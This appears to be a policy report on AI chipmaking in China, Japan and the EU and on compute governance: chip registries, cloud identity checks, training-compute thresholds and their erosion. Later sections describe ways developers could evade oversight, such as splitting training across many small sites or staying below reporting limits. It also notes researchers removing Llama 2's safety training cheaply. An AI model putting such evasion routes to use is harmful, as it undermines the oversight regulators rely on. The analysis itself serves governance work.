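China has the most pressing reason to make its own AI chips, because US export controls bar it from buying the best ones and many of the machines that make them. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Japan and the European Union can buy Nvidia's chips freely. They are paying for fabs mainly to protect themselves against supply disruptions, and few of those fabs could make a GPU.

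### China's state funds

China's main national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, buys shares in chip companies instead of giving them grants. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or roughly $95 billion in total, mostly from the finance ministry, state banks and other state-owned investors. Local governments add their own funds and cheap land, and fabs that make chips at 28 nm or below can be exempt from income tax for up to ten years.

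These sums cover the whole industry, including older chips and ordinary memory, so they are a poor measure of spending on AI chips. Production targets are more informative. China wants to raise its output of 7 nm and 5 nm chips from under 20,000 wafers (presumably per month) to 100,000 within one to two years, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) adds that some of Nikkei's sources described a goal of another 500,000 by 2030. Expansion on that scale would require machines that China mostly can't yet make.

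### Making 7 nm chips without EUV

SMIC's most advanced process is called N+3. It prints patterns with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose wavelength of 193 nm is about 14 times that of EUV. DUV can't print the finest lines directly, so SMIC prints widely spaced lines and multiplies them:

1. Print a set of lines 128 nm apart.
2. Coat the sides of each line with a thin film, then remove the original line. Two lines now stand where there was one.
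3. Repeat the trick on the new lines, which leaves four lines 32 nm apart for every original one.

In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) worked out this sequence by cutting open the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip, and measuring its transistors. According to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6 process, which does use EUV. The 3 nm process that TSMC uses for Rubin fits about twice as many.

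The extra steps add cost and create more chances for a defect. The phone chip also uses a lot of power. Ahmad and Wagner found that Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's design, so it doesn't measure SMIC's process alone. Power use also matters a great deal in data centres.

### How many AI chips can Huawei make?

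Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It based the estimate on how much memory Huawei could get.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

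Together, these Huawei chips have the processing performance of about 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million GPUs with the combined performance of 23 million H100s. Even at the extremes of Epoch's error ranges, Huawei's total performance would reach only 6% of Nvidia's.

Yield figures are much rougher, and none of those cited here comes from SMIC. Morgan Stanley put the yield of the older Ascend 910B at 30% in 2025 and expected 70% by 2027, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. The midpoint for 2026 would be 50%. But Cambricon, a Chinese rival to Huawei that aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, had a yield of only about 20%, Tom's Hardware reports. So 20–50% is a fair range for 2026.

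Huawei seems to have used smaller dies in its Ascend 950 to cope with poor yield. Each 910C has two dies of about 6.65 cm², many of which came from TSMC. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, and its two dies are only about 4 cm² each. Under the yield formula given earlier, a line that gets 30% good dies at the larger size would get 48% at the smaller one. But the resulting chip is weaker. A 910C has about three-quarters of an H100's processing performance and a 950 only half, according to Epoch AI's figures.

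Estimates of SMIC's capacity vary too. Nikkei put all of China at under 20,000 wafers a month, while SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put SMIC alone at 45,000 at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. The disagreement may not matter much yet for Huawei's AI chips. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 4 cm², so 1.07 million Ascend 950s would take about 2,700 wafers a month at a 48% yield, or 6,400 at 20%. Both amounts fit within Nikkei's lower estimate.

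Memory is the tighter limit. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to make HBM in volume, and its technology is about two generations behind. Nvidia has access to roughly 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei. This shortage explains why Huawei built the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model reads the user's prompt. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory speed than writing the answer, so Huawei can save its HBM for the 950DT.

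Huawei could make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM, which would be around 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 is 12–18 million, which is less than Nvidia already makes.

Smaller Chinese designers have less access to SMIC's fabs, so a shortage of wafers may limit them more than a shortage of memory. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's 7 nm capacity a more immediate constraint than design skill. Huawei has 43% of that capacity and Cambricon 11%, according to 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%*. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, should ease the shortage somewhat. It has reportedly started 7 nm production and should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026 (heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*).

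### Two pieces of evidence from late 2026

In November, Epoch AI estimated the size of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes the method. The researchers counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate the power available for servers. They then used Huawei's past sales to work out which chips probably fill the racks.

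The estimate for Horinger is about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest. Given the uncertainty in the Horinger estimate alone, the share could be anywhere from 3% to 12%. By 27 November, Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which would put Horinger at 5.5% of its capacity.

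The study is good evidence that China's biggest sites are far smaller than America's. It is weaker evidence about China's total compute, which could be spread over many medium-sized sites, and satellite images can't show which chips are inside. It also doesn't measure Chinese manufacturing. Nearly all the chips at Horinger are thought to be 910Cs, which relied heavily on TSMC dies and Korean memory, so the site mostly shows what Huawei managed to buy before its foreign supplies ran out. A building that was still under construction in August will be a better test of Chinese manufacturing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will open in early 2028 with Ascend 950 chips.

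DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, provided more encouraging evidence for Huawei on 1 December. It released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, and said the system was already handling heavy user traffic. With prompts averaging 98,000 tokens (pieces of words), half the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and the system then produced each one at about 138 tokens per second, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026).

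DeepSeek reported an input speed of 929,600 tokens per second for each chip, but 97.2% of those tokens were already in a cache from earlier requests, so each chip processed 26,030 per second. DeepSeek also reported revenue of about 118 yuan ($18) per chip per hour, before costs.

So the 950DT can serve a popular model at good speed. DeepSeek did not show that it can train a leading model on these chips, which is harder because tens of thousands of them have to work together for weeks. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run. The December figures also do not show how many 950DTs DeepSeek has or who made their memory.

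### Pressure to buy Chinese

Chinese regulators have pushed companies towards domestic chips. In 2025, they discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 and reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. They also reportedly required data centres with state funding to use domestic AI chips.

Huawei now says that its Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). It is hard to tell how much of this is due to pressure, because the US also restricts what Nvidia can sell there. Huawei has put off selling AI chips abroad because it can't make enough for customers at home, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

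The pressure probably matters more for software. Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can, partly because Huawei's programming tools are years behind Nvidia's. Each developer that has to use Ascend finds faults and helps fix them, which makes the chips more attractive to the next developer. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to be running mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2027 or 2028.

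### Did export controls slow China down or speed it up?

Supporters of the controls point to the gap in output between Huawei and Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half as much as Nvidia. This fits Epoch AI's numbers only if Huawei has no foreign HBM and no substitute for it, which makes the 2026 gap nearly 200-fold. With all of Huawei's sources of memory included, the gap is about 25-fold. CFR has better support for its claim that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more AI compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same processing performance as an H100, so the sale would equal more than three years of Huawei's current output.

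Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who could not buy elsewhere, which no subsidy could have done. SMIC ran its fabs at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised its prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). Nvidia, which would like to sell more in China, has made a similar argument for years. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, also credits tighter controls with accelerating self-sufficiency.

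Company revenue can't settle this. In *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, Ma (2026) attributes much of SMIC's record third quarter to power-control and memory-related chips. CXMT's revenue rose about sevenfold in a year, but a worldwide DRAM shortage had pushed up prices for everyone. Ma also cites industry observers who think China will keep replacing foreign chips whether the US tightens its controls or relaxes them. If they are right, the controls no longer drive the effort, and lifting them wouldn't stop it.

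The history partly supports each side. China already wanted self-sufficiency when it set up the Big Fund in 2014, long before the US restricted AI chips. SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, never let ASML deliver it. Huawei was among the first customers for TSMC's 5 nm process in 2020, then lost access that year. Five years later, its best phone chip used SMIC's N+3 process, which TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found to be well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Huawei therefore went backwards, but SMIC gained a huge customer that would otherwise have stayed with TSMC, and learned a lot from the work.

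It helps to separate controls on chips from controls on machines and memory. Blocking Nvidia's chips creates demand for Huawei's, while blocking EUV machines and HBM limits how far Huawei can meet it. A few things could show which effect is stronger:

- **Huawei's output in 2027.** If it falls once the foreign HBM is gone, the controls are still working. If it keeps growing without much smuggling, Chinese suppliers have filled the gap sooner than Epoch AI expects.
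- **SMIC's next two processes.** Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a twofold lead in transistor density through 2030. A shrinking gap at reasonable yields would suggest that DUV has further to go than most people think.
- **A Chinese EUV machine.** Engineers had reportedly built a prototype by late 2025 but had not made working chips with it. Production use before 2030 would be the best evidence that the controls backfired, particularly if the money and staff arrived after 2019.
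- **What buyers do when they have a choice.** A return to Nvidia would mean that Chinese buyers still need protection from competition to choose Huawei. Beijing's pressure on them makes this test hard to run.

So far, the controls appear to have sharply cut China's supply of AI compute and increased its investment in chipmaking. For a government worried about AI in the next few years, the first effect matters more. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* takes this view, arguing that the controls are about AI, not semiconductors for their own sake. Over ten or fifteen years, the second effect could easily matter more.

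### Japan

Japan made about half the world's chips in the late 1980s but later fell far behind in processors. Before TSMC arrived, the most advanced logic chips made in Japan were around 40 nm. The country remains very strong in chipmaking machines, silicon wafers and the light-sensitive chemicals used in EUV lithography. The government is now funding two quite different efforts to rebuild logic chipmaking.

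The safer one is TSMC's site in Kumamoto, which Sony, Denso and Toyota partly own. Japan promised up to ¥476 billion for the first fab and ¥732 billion for the second, about ¥1.2 trillion in all. In return, TSMC must keep producing for at least ten years and increase output when chips are short. The first fab opened on schedule and has been making 12–28 nm chips since the end of 2024, mostly for cars and image sensors, but this technology is not advanced enough for a leading GPU. TSMC first planned to make 6 nm chips at the second fab, but in February 2026 its chief executive told Japan's prime minister that it would make 3 nm chips there instead, using the same process as Rubin. In October, TSMC still listed Japan among the places where it was adding 3 nm capacity.

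Rapidus is Japan's riskier project. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded it in 2022 to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido with technology from IBM. It started a pilot line in April 2025, showed working 2 nm transistors that July, and aims for volume production in 2027. The government planned to raise its total support to about ¥2.9 trillion (roughly $19 billion) by fiscal 2027, far more than private investors have put in. Part of the government's money buys shares, including a "golden share" that lets it veto certain decisions.

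Going from a working transistor to a profitable chip will be hard for Rapidus, which has never made any chip in volume and is starting with a process that TSMC reached after decades of practice on earlier ones. Its yield on large dies will probably be low at first. Rapidus hopes to attract customers by finishing small orders faster than TSMC does, which might suit start-ups or designers of specialised AI chips. Tenstorrent, an American designer of AI chips, has agreed to work with it. Nvidia is a less likely customer, because it would want millions of dies.

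TSMC's Kumamoto plant is more likely to succeed than Rapidus. But TSMC decides what the plant makes and when, and the Japanese government wants its own supply. That is the main argument for spending more than twice as much on Rapidus.

### The European Union

The EU Chips Act took effect in September 2023. Its main goal was to raise Europe's share of world chip production by value from about 10% to 20% by 2030. The European Commission spoke of €43 billion in public and private investment, but most of the public money has to come from national governments. The Act lets them subsidise a plant if it is the first of its kind in Europe. In a declared shortage, the Commission can require subsidised plants to fill priority orders first.

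Europe is almost certain to miss the 20% target. In 2024, the Commission forecast a share of 11.7% by 2030. The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, called the target essentially unrealistic in April 2025 and noted that the Commission controlled only about 5% of the money it was counting on. The AI boom probably makes the target harder to reach, because the value of world chip production is rising fastest in chips that Europe doesn't make. Europe's share could therefore fall even if its fabs increase their output every year.

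In July 2025, Intel cancelled the largest project, a €30 billion leading-edge site in Magdeburg that was to receive almost €10 billion in German aid. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden is going ahead with €5 billion from Germany and should start production by the end of 2027. It will make 12–28 nm chips for cars and factories. That makes sense for German industry, which suffered badly from the 2021 chip shortage, but it won't increase Europe's supply of AI chips.

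In September 2025, all 27 member states called for a revised Chips Act with faster approvals and more attention to areas where Europe is already strong. The Commission scheduled its proposal, usually called Chips Act 2.0, for 2026. The first Act took 19 months to go from proposal to law, so at the same pace the revision would take effect in late 2027 at the earliest. The EU is also planning AI "gigafactories", data centres that will each use around 100,000 advanced AI chips from Asia.

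### What each could contribute to a leading GPU

A Rubin GPU needs two large 3 nm dies, eight stacks of HBM4 and a package big enough to hold them.

| Part | China | Japan | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processor dies | 7 nm-class | 12–28 nm; 3 nm and 2 nm planned | Intel's 4 nm-class process in Ireland; 12–28 nm planned in Dresden |
| HBM | Early production, about two generations behind | Advanced DRAM dies from Micron's Hiroshima plant | None |
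| Advanced packaging | In use for Ascend chips | Development lines; strong in materials | No large-scale GPU packaging |
| EUV machines | Cannot buy them | Buys them from ASML | ASML makes them |

China is the only one of the three that already makes AI chips in large numbers, but it has the worst tools. Japan could make better processor dies than China by around 2028, though they might still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, as dies made in Arizona do now. The EU is furthest from making a GPU, though no one can make Nvidia's Rubin without Dutch lithography machines and German mirrors. The EU's best starting point is Intel's fab in Ireland, but that fab mainly makes Intel's own processors, and the EU would still have to import all the memory.

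## How does control of chips help a government enforce AI safeguards, and where does it fail?

A government that controls AI chips can find out who has enough compute to train a powerful model, and can cut off developers who break its rules. This control works best on large training runs. It is much less effective for existing models, because a few chips can run them, and it weakens every year as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute.

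This approach is usually called compute governance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for it. Its 19 authors, five of whom worked at OpenAI at the time, disagreed about which of the paper's policy ideas would be desirable.

### Why chips are easier to govern than code

Large clusters of AI chips are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, so it needs a big building, a grid connection and usually many permits. Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate the size of Huawei's data centre in Horinger. But images can't show what the chips are computing, and most large data centres hold ordinary servers.

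Chips are also excludable, meaning whoever has them can stop others from using them. For example, a cloud company can disconnect a customer. By contrast, anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

Compute is also easy to measure, unlike the talent of a research team. An inspector can count the chips in a cluster, look up their speed, and calculate an upper limit on what the cluster could train in a month.

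Leading-edge AI chips come from very few suppliers. A government with influence over Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory could learn where nearly every new chip goes, but most governments have no such influence.

Sastry and colleagues think these properties could help governments in three ways. The first and most modest is seeing who is training large models. The second is steering compute, for example by giving university researchers cheap access to it. At the extreme, governments could slow the whole field with a "compute reserve" that buys up new chips and releases them gradually, much as some countries manage oil stocks. The third is making developers follow rules on testing and security.

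Chip controls focus on training because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips in one place, while copies of the finished model can run almost anywhere. However, most harm would come from how people use a model.

### From a chip sale to a penalty

Suppose a law says that outside experts must test any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP before its developer releases it. A limit like this is a training-compute threshold. The number of chips needed to reach it is

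chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × seconds)

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but in real training it spends much of its time waiting for data. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 and the run lasts 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the developer needs about 32,000 chips. The law could then work as follows:

1. The chipmaker tells a registry that it has sold 40,000 GPUs to a cloud company, and gives their serial numbers and the address of the data centre. If the buyer is abroad, an export licence can require the same details.
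2. The cloud company checks the identity of any customer who wants a very large amount of compute, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. A developer books 32,000 GPUs for 90 days, and the cloud company informs the regulator.
3. The cloud company counts the hours each chip is in use, which it does anyway for billing. The total for this run is 69 million chip-hours. Network traffic also looks different during training than when a model is answering users, so the company can get a fair idea of what the customer is doing without reading its data.
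4. The developer releases the model without the tests. The regulator compares the release with the cloud company's records, fines the developer and orders the cloud company to stop running the model.

With the billing records, the regulator can also ignore customers who used too few chip-hours to reach 10^26 FLOP. Reaching it on H100s would take at least 14 million chip-hours, even at the chip's faster 8-bit speed.

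Cutting off a developer's compute can be a much bigger penalty than a fine. California's SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold, caps fines for large developers at $1 million per violation. At an illustrative rent of $3 per GPU per hour, 32,000 GPUs cost $2.3 million a day. A developer that still had to pay this rent while suspended would lose about as much as the maximum fine in ten hours.

The United States has had only parts of this system. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' locations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Notes*, a page from the AI evaluation group METR, lists the main current rules on frontier developers as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the EU's Code of Practice. Rules like these depend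 heavily on what developers report about themselves, so records from chipmakers and cloud companies would be a useful second source.

Relying on cloud companies to enforce safeguards has some weaknesses. Google and Meta own most of the chips they use, so no outside cloud company would monitor that use. A developer could rent from five providers and stay below the reporting limit at each, unless the regulator added up its usage across all five. Cloud companies also earn more when they approve more customers. Sastry and colleagues therefore want regulators to decide who gets access and cloud companies only to carry out those decisions.

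### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

The biggest problem with a fixed threshold is that developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls 27-fold in three years. A model that took 32,000 chips to train would then take about 1,200.

This also makes training harder to detect. At the power use that Sastry and colleagues assume, 32,000 H100s draw about 41 megawatts and 1,200 draw 1.5, which is less than many factories use. Compute is also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar is multiplied by about 1.3 each year, while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates about 1.5. Combined with the threefold gain in efficiency, this would cut the cost of a $200 million run to $2–4 million in three years.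 The 2026 chip shortage raised chip rental prices, so the fall may come later than this.

Nobody knows the true rate of progress with much confidence. The table applies several published estimates to the same 90-day run.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the estimate comes from | Chips after one year | Chips after three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.23× | Experiments on small models | 14,400 | 2,900 |
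| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 10,700 | 1,200 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 5,400 | 150 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | 3,200 | 32 |
| 60× | MIRI's estimate | 540 | 1, for about 13 days |

The figures in the last column depend heavily on the rate. Those in the lower rows are not realistic forecasts, because a rate measured over a year or two may not last for three, and a single chip would not have enough memory to train a large model.

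Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that published estimates, including their margins of error, range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Anson Ho, who wrote it, gives a best guess of 10 and puts an 80% chance on the rate being between 2 and 50. Ho acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, benchmarks quickly stop being useful, and a critic has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's papers estimates.

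The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. The figure is based on how fast the least compute any model had used to reach each capability level fell over time. Epoch AI warns that such trends are often estimated from a handful of models, and that some estimates have been absurd, such as 30,000-fold progress in a year.

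Much of the measured progress may also be unavailable to someone with few chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run. In its experiments, a modern Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the 2.23-fold estimate extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger.

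Better training data probably explains a good part of the rest. Distillation is one source of such data. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance using 3% of the training compute. Limits on chips do little to stop distillation, though restricting who can query the strongest models might do more.

Compute governance still works well for the leading developers despite efficiency gains, because they also use those gains to build better models. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that pace, the largest runs would be 125 times bigger in three years. The company with 1,200 chips could match today's 10^26 model, but the leaders would be far ahead of it and would still need enormous clusters.

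How reassuring this is depends on the danger. If a government mainly worries about the most capable model, a threshold that rises with the frontier could work for a long time. If it worries about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a dangerous virus, chip controls only delay the danger. The fall from 32,000 chips to 1,200 takes three years at threefold progress a year, and 17 months at tenfold. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the delay, and the more powerful models that only large developers have, to build defences such as better protection against new diseases.

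Progress may have sped up in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models predicted a fixed set of text before any further training. Their prediction error fell about seven times faster from early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Bigger training runs could explain part of this, so it isn't a direct measure of efficiency, but it is a reason to doubt that a threshold set in 2023 still separates the same kinds of model.

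Some developers would rather measure a model's performance than its compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies base shared safety standards on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A count of FLOP can include that stage as well as earlier training. It is also easier for outsiders to check, because cloud companies record chip-hours, while measuring perplexity requires access to the model.

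### Training across many small sites

A rule that covers only large clusters relies on large training runs needing such clusters. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, so they need very fast connections. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites merge their results. This requires far less communication, so the sites can be in different cities.

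In 2024 Sastry and colleagues considered it technically infeasible to train a model across huge numbers of scattered gaming GPUs. By 2026 both leading AI companies and smaller groups were publishing research on efficient distributed training, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Barnett, who works at MIRI, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and counts distributed training among the main ways to evade a threshold.

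The 32,000-chip run could, for example, be split across 64 sites with 500 chips each. A rule for clusters of 1,000 chips or more would not apply to any of them. But the developer would still need 32,000 chips in total, and probably more to make up for the slower connections. A registry that added up each buyer's purchases could reveal this, even if no single site looked unusual.

Barnett also suggests that a government could limit the total memory of clusters it doesn't monitor, or lower the cluster size at which monitoring begins. It could ask internet providers to look for the traffic that distributed training produces, though a skilled developer might disguise it. As a last resort, intelligence agencies could search for hidden sites.

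These responses are much weaker if the run is also more efficient. If it needs only 1,200 chips, each of the 64 sites has about 19, which fit in two or three servers. A buyer could get those through several companies without attracting much attention.

### Models that run on a few chips

A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train, but a few GPUs can run it. The weights of the largest open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte and fit in the memory of four Rubin GPUs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score has dropped by a factor of five to ten each year.

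Control of chips still matters when AI is used on a large scale. Serving millions of people takes thousands of chips in data centres, and running a large workforce of AI researchers would too. Some models also do better when they spend more compute on each problem. If a dangerous task required a lot of extra compute, only large clusters could do it, and a regulator could monitor those. Chip control does not stop a criminal who needs only one good answer and can get it from a few chips.

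Specialised models can be small from the start. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. On the earlier assumptions, 32 chips could perform 10^23 FLOP in 90 days. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, but a rule at that level also covers many harmless projects. Sastry and colleagues accept that chip controls can't reliably restrict small models and that governments need other rules for them.

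Once a developer releases a model's weights, control of chips is close to useless. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. A recall wouldn't work either, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Barnett points out that this problem begins before release, since ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different machines.

The best reply is to act before the weights are published. A government can use compute records to find out which developers are training large models, and require them to test those models first. This works for developers under its own law, but the United States can't order DeepSeek to test a model before releasing it from China. It can only make the chips harder to get, which may delay the model but doesn't make it safer.

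### Chips already sold

New rules are easiest to apply to new chips. A regulator starting now would also have to locate the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Old chips stay useful for years, as the high rental prices for Hopper GPUs in 2026 showed.

Chips sold before a registry begins become a less serious problem as the world's stock of AI compute grows. If the stock keeps tripling every year, they will make up a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. Most existing compute is also in a fairly small number of large data centres, whose owners are easy to identify.

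But if a registry missed 1% of those 20 million chips, the missing 200,000 would be enough for six simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips early and to discourage sales to small buyers, who could rent compute from large data centres instead. Smuggled chips are the hardest to find because they may leave no sales records.

Because of limits like these, some analysts doubt that chips are a lasting chokepoint. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling is widespread, that developers can improve their models without more hardware, and that countries also benefit from the wide use of small, cheap models. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model at much lower cost than its American competitors, partly by using synthetic data and managing memory better.

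DeepSeek is mixed evidence, because it made good use of limited hardware but went back to Nvidia's chips when it could not train R2 on Huawei's. Chatham House accepts that export controls restrict the compute available to Chinese companies. It recommends compute thresholds, identity checks by cloud companies, and limits on who can use the most advanced models and how heavily, which is close to what Sastry and colleagues propose. Chatham House mainly disagrees with governments that treat export controls as sufficient.

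### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government has already forced a leading developer to withdraw models, and it did so without using control of chips. In the second week of June 2026, Anthropic widely released Fable 5, a limited version of its more powerful model Mythos 5. It had allowed very few customers to use Mythos 5 because of fears that the model could help hackers.

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department used export-control law to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic said it could be sure of complying only by switching the models off for everyone. It received the order in the afternoon and had taken them offline by that night.

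Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it did not specify the security concerns (AP, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). A senior official later blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling vulnerabilities (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

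The order worked because Anthropic is an American company with offices, staff, customers and bank accounts that US law can reach. The government didn't need to know where the company's chips were. It didn't need a mandatory testing law either. The executive order Trump had signed ten days earlier set up only a voluntary framework for vetting advanced models before release.

The case is weaker evidence about training, because the models already existed and everyone knew about Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. If a company were training a dangerous model in secret, officials would first have to find out. Records of chip sales and cloud use could help with that, but the June order is not evidence of how well they would work.

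### Which developers does control of hardware reach?

Control of chips adds least to a government's power over companies it can already command. It adds more when a developer is hiding something, or is based abroad but depends on domestic suppliers.

| Developer | What a government can do without chips | What control of chips adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic company that obeys the law | Give orders and impose fines | A check on the company's own reports |
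| Domestic company hiding a training run | Rely on whistleblowers and searches | Sales and cloud records that may reveal it |
| Foreign company renting domestic cloud compute | Threaten its access to the market | Power to cut it off at once |
| Foreign company that has bought imported chips | Threaten its access to the market | Power over its next purchase |
| Foreign company using its own country's chips | Negotiate with its government | Limits on chipmaking machines and memory |
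| Anyone running downloaded weights | Prosecute after a crime | Almost nothing |

For the United States, most of the leading developers are in the first row. The US government can regulate them all by passing a law, but so far it has had trouble deciding what the rules should be.

China is the main case where control of chips gives the United States power it would otherwise lack, but that power is crude. American controls can keep Chinese developers well behind in compute, but not below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Huawei's expected output for 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, is enough on paper for 27 training runs of that size at once. The controls also give Chinese developers no particular reason to test their models, unless Washington offers chips in return.

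Most other governments control neither the chips nor the large cloud companies. The EU relies on access to its market instead. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. An American company that wants European customers therefore has a strong reason to comply, wherever its chips are.

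### Surveillance and concentrated power

A system that can find a secret training run can also collect a lot of information about lawful work. Cloud records might reveal a company's research plans or when its next model is due. Reports to a regulator would tempt foreign spies and competitors. Sastry and colleagues warn that a leak could spread the dangerous methods the rules were meant to contain.

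Control over compute also gives officials power over who may do research. A government could deny chips to its critics, or large companies could lobby for rules that keep small competitors out. The compute reserve would be especially open to abuse because a single body would decide how fast the entire field advanced. If regulators could switch chips off remotely, as some proposals would allow, a hacker might gain the same ability.

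The June order shows how this could go wrong. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But the company lost two products in an afternoon, without a public hearing or, by its account, a specific explanation. If officials had the same freedom to cut off compute, they could stop a company's research as well as its sales.

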